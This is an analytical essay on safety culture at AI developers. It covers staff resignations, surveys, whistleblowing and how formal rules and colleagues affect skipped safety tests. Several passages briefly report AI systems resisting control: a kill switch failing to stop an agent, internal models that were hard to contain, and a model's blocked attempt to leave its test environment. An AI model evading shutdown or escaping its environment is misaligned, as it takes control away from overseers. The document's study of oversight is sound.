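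Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces Coxon's reasons for resigning. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build advanced AI first. Coxon considered Anthropic's safety work sincere, but he thought no company could safely build systems that outperform people across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

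Two Anthropic employees backed parts of his account that night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

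Colleagues also reacted in private. Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* describes a chat among Anthropic workers, seen by the New York Times. One employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying". Another thought it was good that he "took the group chat public". A fuller version of the report in The Irish Times draws on accounts from a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six people told the reporters that staff were urging top executives to pause development.

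Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin acknowledged that people might be wondering whether to leave, and asked those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage. If the coalition succeeds, colleagues would help enforce the formal system instead of weakening it. It is unclear how many current employees have joined.

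The reporting shows that Coxon's resignation prompted people to speak. Hubinger began the post by saying that Coxon was right, and the messages in the group chat were about Coxon's statement. The reporting does not show that he changed their beliefs. Hubinger had signed the July petition, as had Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who voiced their concerns publicly later that week. The chat messages suggest that the group's members already agreed with Coxon.

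Other events could also have encouraged the employees. Nine of them described meetings about safety after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings days before Coxon left. On the Saturday after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, but he had already supported the petition in July, so staff pressure may have affected only its timing.

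Axios reported that critics see such warnings as hype that raises the companies' valuations and invites regulation favouring the largest developers. Staff who own shares could benefit if their company is known for building powerful technology. This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, because he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

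### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

After the October dismissals, David Robinson also left OpenAI and explained why in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked there for three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

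Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He thought it came from a culture in which people are confident that they can solve each problem as it arises. Launches followed one another too quickly for the company to take the care he considered necessary. People Matters quotes his view that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent, as examples of the results.

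OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

The reply does not fully answer the criticism, because a company can stop after a serious incident and still rush its routine launches. Records of how often safety staff asked for more time, and how often they got it, would be better evidence for either side.

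Robinson argues that the framework does less good because of how the people around it work. This amounts to a positive d in the equation for misconduct, with hurried colleagues in place of self-interested ones. His account is valuable because he saw the framework in use at close range. But it comes from one company, and he could not observe how the same rules would have worked at a slower one.

Robinson's remedy is also more formal than his diagnosis. He wanted AI developers to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. Those industries depend heavily on written procedures. For example, a formal rule setting a minimum testing period before each launch would force the culture to slow down, provided executives could not waive it whenever a competitor released something.

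### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in tests.

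Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that they would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It cited a recent model whose early training it had delayed for security work. Unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which supports Anthropic's point about internal models. Keeping models internal would also leave more of the checking to employees, because outside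 users could not discover problems themselves.

Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate exists, but not how many employees take each side. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones, but those who fear losing their jobs may say nothing, so the sample could also miss some of the most worried employees.

The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Marks's statement that senior employees are more concerned. Both could be right if executives are frightened but believe competitors leave them no choice. Most employees see only executives' decisions, so a decision to continue can look like indifference.

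Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in general releases six days after the article appeared. Employees' objections may have contributed, but the company was already delaying training when Axios asked it for comment, and the order of events alone doesn't show what persuaded him.

### What colleagues learn from each choice

Employees who carry on working can send opposite signals. A researcher who completes every required test even though the launch is late shows colleagues that the rules matter, while one who helps with a launch despite private doubts seems to approve of it. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist. If both are right, many employees may have underestimated how widely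 colleagues shared their concern.

An objection inside the company corrects that impression only for those who hear it, and its effect on them depends on what managers do next. Colleagues learn that objecting is worthwhile if managers postpone a release to investigate, but they may conclude that the next objection will be useless if managers listen politely and change nothing.

A public resignation reaches everyone and shows that at least one person thought the matter serious enough to quit over. It also removes that person from later meetings. This matters in, for example, a hypothetical team of ten where six members privately think a release is premature. The first will object even if alone, the second only if one other person has objected, the third only if two have, and so on.

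| What the first person does | Objections at the release meeting |
|---|---|
| Stays and objects | 6 |
| Stays and says nothing | 0 |
| Leaves quietly | 0 |
| Resigns publicly, and the second person treats this as an objection | 5 |

At an AI company, a public resignation works almost as well as an objection, but perhaps for only one release. By the next release, colleagues may have stopped thinking about it, and nobody else in the team is willing to be the first to object. The outcome then depends on whether the person hired as a replacement is willing to do so.

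This mechanism is possible but unconfirmed, because reporters recorded what colleagues said after the resignations but not whether those colleagues later tested models more carefully or opposed more releases. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but that OpenAI's pace made this nearly impossible.

Resignations can remove a large share of a company's careful staff. According to Nolan (2025), the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks there had left. Those who stay then have a smaller share of careful colleagues, as at the advisory firms that honest advisers left. Coxon's case differs slightly because he helped to make models more capable. His departure removed a cautious colleague from that work, where such people may be scarcer than in a safety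 team.

### Tolerance or failed channels

A company with many public critics among its current employees may have a healthier culture than one with none. Hubinger and Marks said under their own names that their employer did not know how to make its future products safe. If they had expected to lose their jobs for this, they would probably have kept quiet or spoken anonymously.

People may instead go public because objecting internally has failed. Robinson's account supports this, since he helped write OpenAI's rules and still thought he could achieve more from outside. The petition is not evidence of it, because its goal is an international agreement, which no company could bring about through its internal reporting channels.

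A company can also tolerate objections without acting on them, which would leave employees free to speak but still with good reason to resign. To tell whether this is happening, one would need to know how often internal objections had changed a test, a safeguard or a release date.

A company's tolerance of dissent can also be hard to judge from one person's experience. Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI later dismissed him. The company says his criticism had nothing to do with the dismissal. If so, his post is still evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. If he is right about the reason, colleagues who were reassured by his post were mistaken.

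## How far findings from other workplaces apply to AI safety teams

Studies of managers, employees and financial advisers differ on the sign of d, the interaction term in the equation for misconduct, and none measured it in an AI safety team. Its sign in safety teams can therefore only be inferred, and the inference depends on how closely their work resembles the workplaces in those studies. The closest evidence comes from surveys of and interviews with people who build AI.

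### Surveys of AI company staff

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, ran its first survey of insiders in 2025. It sent a separate link for each company through its own contacts and put out an open call. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution. About 55 per cent of respondents did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

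People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey have probably thought about whistleblowing more than their colleagues, so awareness of policies among all staff could be even lower than the survey suggests. Respondents may also distrust authority more, which makes the answers about government less reliable. Anthropic published its reporting policy after the survey, which should have made at least that policy easier to find.

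AIWI has since developed a second survey with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and plans to publish a report. The survey includes questions about trivial details that only insiders should know, to keep out impostors. Respondents can skip any question, including the name of their employer, and AIWI will not compare companies. These precautions should encourage honest answers, but they make d hard to estimate, because estimating it requires knowing how rules and colleagues differ between workplaces.

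*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82 per cent could include people who kept quiet only about an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" are also a much wider group than safety staff at frontier developers, so the figure is weak evidence about how often those staff keep quiet.

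AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Without knowing how many concerns staff raised internally, we can't tell whether internal channels are failing or these were just the few concerns they did not resolve.

### Interviews that point both ways

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness, privacy and safety in AI. In studies from before 2023, this work usually depended on individual advocates, and many developers had never tested a model for bias. More recent studies describe specialist staff and regular procedures, and some companies now assess employees partly on how well they document their models. But practitioners still lacked training and organisational support, and some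 worried that documentation was increasingly done just to meet requirements.

Donig reports in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that jobs focused on ethics fell from 58 per cent of responsible-technology positions in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance came to dominate. These are shares of a changing total, so they don't show how many ethics jobs disappeared. But they suggest that companies were adding formal procedures while reducing the role of people whose job was to raise awkward questions.

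Two studies from 2026 suggest opposite signs for d. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (The University of Manchester, 2026) reports that engineers recognised the risks but lacked the authority to act on them. Deadlines and rewards for speed had turned their companies' ethics procedures into what the researchers call "compliance theatre". If rules have little effect where everyone is rushing, d is positive. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes the moral fatigue of people who do ethical AI work with little support, and recommends explicit processes so that the work no longer depends on the determination of isolated individuals. d is negative if such processes help most where colleagues offer no support.

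Interviews can make either mechanism believable, but researchers have to compare strong and weak procedures among both careful and careless colleagues to choose between them. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments. Most participants worked on ordinary products rather than frontier models.

### Safety culture at nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has more experience measuring safety culture than AI developers, who are only starting to ask about it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of outside experts to assess the safety culture of nuclear facilities. They look at training, attitudes to safety, leaders' commitment, how staff report risks and whether safety receives enough resources. The paper suggests that AI developers might have to score high enough on a similar independent assessment.

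A single score would hide the interaction between formal systems, such as training and reporting channels, and informal attitudes, though, because it would add them together. A developer with excellent rules and careless staff could get the same score as one with poor rules and careful staff, so assessors would need to report formal systems and attitudes separately. Regulators can also compare many nuclear plants, because there are more than 400 power reactors in the world. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so the useful comparisons would have to be between teams or between launches.

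Scores based on documents can also give credit for irrelevant passages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's company, 50 per cent for risk culture, partly because it mentions surveys of employees. But the passage the paper quotes is about surveying staff on what they expect from future AI, such as gains in capability, not on whether they feel able to object to a release.

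*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the study of industrial disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install with predictable results. A good culture allows a junior pilot to override a senior one, but authority and incentives determine whether this changes what happens. Similarly, a right to stop a launch at an AI company would be of little use unless staff felt free to exercise it, which suggests that formal authority and a good safety culture each make the other more effective.

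### Shares and the cost of objecting

A buyer who keeps a supplier's gift of wine gets all the benefit, whereas staff at an AI company may each gain only a little from a faster release through their shares. Suppose a researcher holds $2 million of shares, including $500,000 that they would lose if they left now. If skipping a test brings a launch forward and adds 0.1 per cent to the company's value, the researcher's shares gain $2,000. If objecting carries a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, it costs the researcher $25,000 on average. In this example, the shares give the researcher a much stronger reason to keep quiet than to hurry the launch.

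The sums are realistic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI in 2024 at nearly $2 million. OpenAI has dropped the terms that threatened equity already earned. But according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the company employs most of its staff at will, so it can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could still lose future payouts.

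Shares also give colleagues a reason to resent an objector. In the example, a thousand people with the same holding would together lose $2 million if the researcher insisted on the test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may be especially likely to censor themselves when a release or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone. This is closer to the informal pressure in Smith-Crowe and colleagues' survey than to the self-interest of the German managers, who ran separate departments. In the survey, formal systems were associated with less deception mainly where informal pressure was strong. If the resemblance holds, d is more likely to be negative.

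But a disaster would hurt shareholders too, and Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its pause in November. How these incentives balance may depend on when staff can sell their shares. An employee who can sell soon after a launch has less to lose from a failure that comes to light a year later. In September, The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list their shares.

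### What colleagues can see

Peers can weaken a rule by example only if others see them break it. Everyone in a purchasing department may see the wine, but only the few people who work on a test might notice that it was skipped. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, recalled that a former OpenAI employee said he often couldn't tell the person beside him what he was working on. Koch said that an unnamed frontier company had no working monitoring for three or four weeks after a major release. If few people there knew, the lapse can't have changed many colleagues' idea of what was normal, but few could have reported it either.

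Secrecy should make peer effects strong within a safety team and weak between teams. The police studies fit this pattern, since misconduct appeared to spread among London officers who shared a manager but not among Dallas officers who met on calls. A developer might have one team that routinely skips tests and another in which nobody would consider it, so a company-wide average would not describe either team.

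### Clear rules and credible penalties

In Koetz and Hudson's experiment, when peers were dishonest, strong punishment worked better with a clear code than with a vague one. Some rules in safety frameworks are as clear as a ban on gifts, such as a requirement to run a named test before release. Others, such as a requirement for "adequate" safeguards, leave room for argument. If this finding carries over to AI safety teams, strong punishment is more likely to work when a required test is missing than when people dispute whether the safeguards were good enough.

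Penalties are less convincing as a deterrent. The maximum fine per violation under California's law is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have to publish a framework. Tenbrunsel and Messick found that weak sanctions can lead people to treat an ethical choice as a business one, and executives could easily treat a fine this small as a cost of launching early.

The penalties that staff have heard about are for conduct other than skipping tests. For example, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly mishandling information. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it also dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Whatever the reasons for these dismissals, a researcher who has heard of them, but not of anyone losing a job over a skipped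 test, may conclude that objecting is riskier than going along.

### Breaking a rule for safety's sake

Nearly all the earlier studies concern people who break rules for their own benefit or convenience. Safety staff may also break rules because they think doing so will make AI safer. A researcher might share confidential results with an outside expert, or replace a required test with one they consider more revealing. Even skipping a test to save time can seem responsible to someone who believes a less careful competitor will otherwise get ahead.

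The equation would give different results for such acts. Unselfish colleagues should reduce how many tests people skip for convenience, but they might increase how many secrets people share for the public good. If so, c, the direct effect of self-focused peers, would be positive for skipped tests and negative for unauthorised sharing. A study that counted both as misconduct could find no peer effect because the two effects cancelled out. Researchers would have to count skipped tests and unauthorised sharing separately, and record when a team had replaced a test with a better one.

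Ethics training would probably also work differently in AI safety teams. Studying more ethics seems to have made financial advisers less likely to cheat customers. The same lessons could give a researcher who already cares about the public more reason to share a secret.

### When serious failures are rare

A developer can't learn much about its safety rules by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If each release carried a 14 per cent risk of catastrophe, the developer would still have about a one-in-20 chance of releasing 20 models without one. Such a record is therefore compatible with anything from negligible danger to a risk that no regulator would accept, and comparing two developers' records would be even less informative.

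Less serious failures, such as the 80 incidents California alleges at OpenAI, are more common and would provide more data, but their number depends on the models as well as the staff. A careful team with a very capable model could have more incidents than a careless team with a weak one.

Skipped tests are a better measure of conduct because they are common enough to count and depend directly on what staff do, but nobody knows how much each one adds to the risk of disaster. Colleagues might also have less influence over whether someone skips a test for biological weapons than over whether they skip a routine check, in line with Koetz and Hudson's suggestion about harmful acts.

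### A skipped test before a launch

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to launch a model on Friday. On Tuesday, a safety researcher sees two colleagues mark a required three-day test as "not applicable", although it plainly applies. The researcher has a similar test to run.

Under the developer's weak system, the requirement appears in a document and nobody checks it. Under its strong system, a manager not involved in the launch must sign for every omitted test, and the board receives a list of omissions. If d is positive, the researcher assumes that the signature is a formality, because colleagues obtain it without difficulty. If d is negative, the signature helps the researcher resist, because they can say that the launch can't go ahead without it and don't have to accuse anyone of carelessness.

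The table gives the number of required tests skipped per 100 in each situation. All the figures are invented.

| System | Colleagues rarely skip tests | Colleagues often skip tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 30 |
| Strong, if d is positive | 4 | 28 |
| Strong, if d is negative | 8 | 15 |

If d is positive, the strong system prevents six omissions per 100 tests in careful teams but only two in careless ones. The developer should then address the carelessness first, perhaps by changing those teams' managers or no longer rewarding people for meeting launch dates. If d is negative, the strong system prevents two omissions per 100 tests in careful teams and 15 in careless ones, so the careless teams should get it first.

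If the strong system halved omissions everywhere, d would also be negative, so reports of such results should include percentages as well as absolute numbers.

### Data that could settle the sign

To estimate d, the developer could first ask every team, anonymously, how often colleagues skip tests and whether they would respect someone who delayed a launch. It could then introduce the strong system in one team after another, in random order, which would prevent it from giving the strictest rules to the worst teams. The developer could not assign careless colleagues at random, so differences between teams might still come partly from other features, such as tighter deadlines.

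| Measurement | If d is positive | If d is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tests per 100 | Fall more in careful teams | Fall more in careless teams |
| Share of near misses that staff report | Rises more in careful teams | Rises more in careless teams |
| Staff who say they could use the rule to delay a launch | Increase more where colleagues approve of delays | Increase more where colleagues disapprove |

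With 100 tests in each of the four combinations of system and team, the margin of error for d would be about 14 omissions per 100 tests, too wide to distinguish the two cases in the first table reliably. With 1,000 tests in each, it would be about 4.5, narrow enough to distinguish a d of +4 from one of −13, but not from zero. The real margin would be wider because members of a team influence each other, so their decisions are not independent. Several developers would probably have to pool their data.

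Near misses are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a filter blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to base the reporting of AI accidents and near misses on systems in nuclear power and aviation. But the number of reports can be a misleading measure of safety. If staff report a quarter of 40 near misses, the company receives 10 reports. If near misses then fall to 30 and staff report 60 per cent of them, it receives 18, even though it has become safer. The company could find the share that staff report by comparing reports with automatic logs.

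More internal reports can be a good sign in other industries too. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms, which found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. AIWI also wants AI companies to publish how many reports they resolve and what share of the people who made reports later left. That share would help show whether reporting damages careers if the company compared it with turnover among similar staff who had reported nothing.

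An outside body should probably run the team surveys. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which employees had attended training on the internal whistleblowing process. Staff who expect to be monitored in this way may not believe an employer's promise of anonymity, especially in a small team. Evaluators who already work inside a company, such as METR's team at Anthropic, could collect the answers and publish only results combined across several teams.

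Skipped tests are the easiest of the three to count and to disguise. Under a strict system, a hurried team may run a test carelessly and record a pass. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests bonuses for compliance, but a bonus for completed tests would make this more tempting. Someone outside the team would have to rerun a random sample of the tests to check the recorded results.
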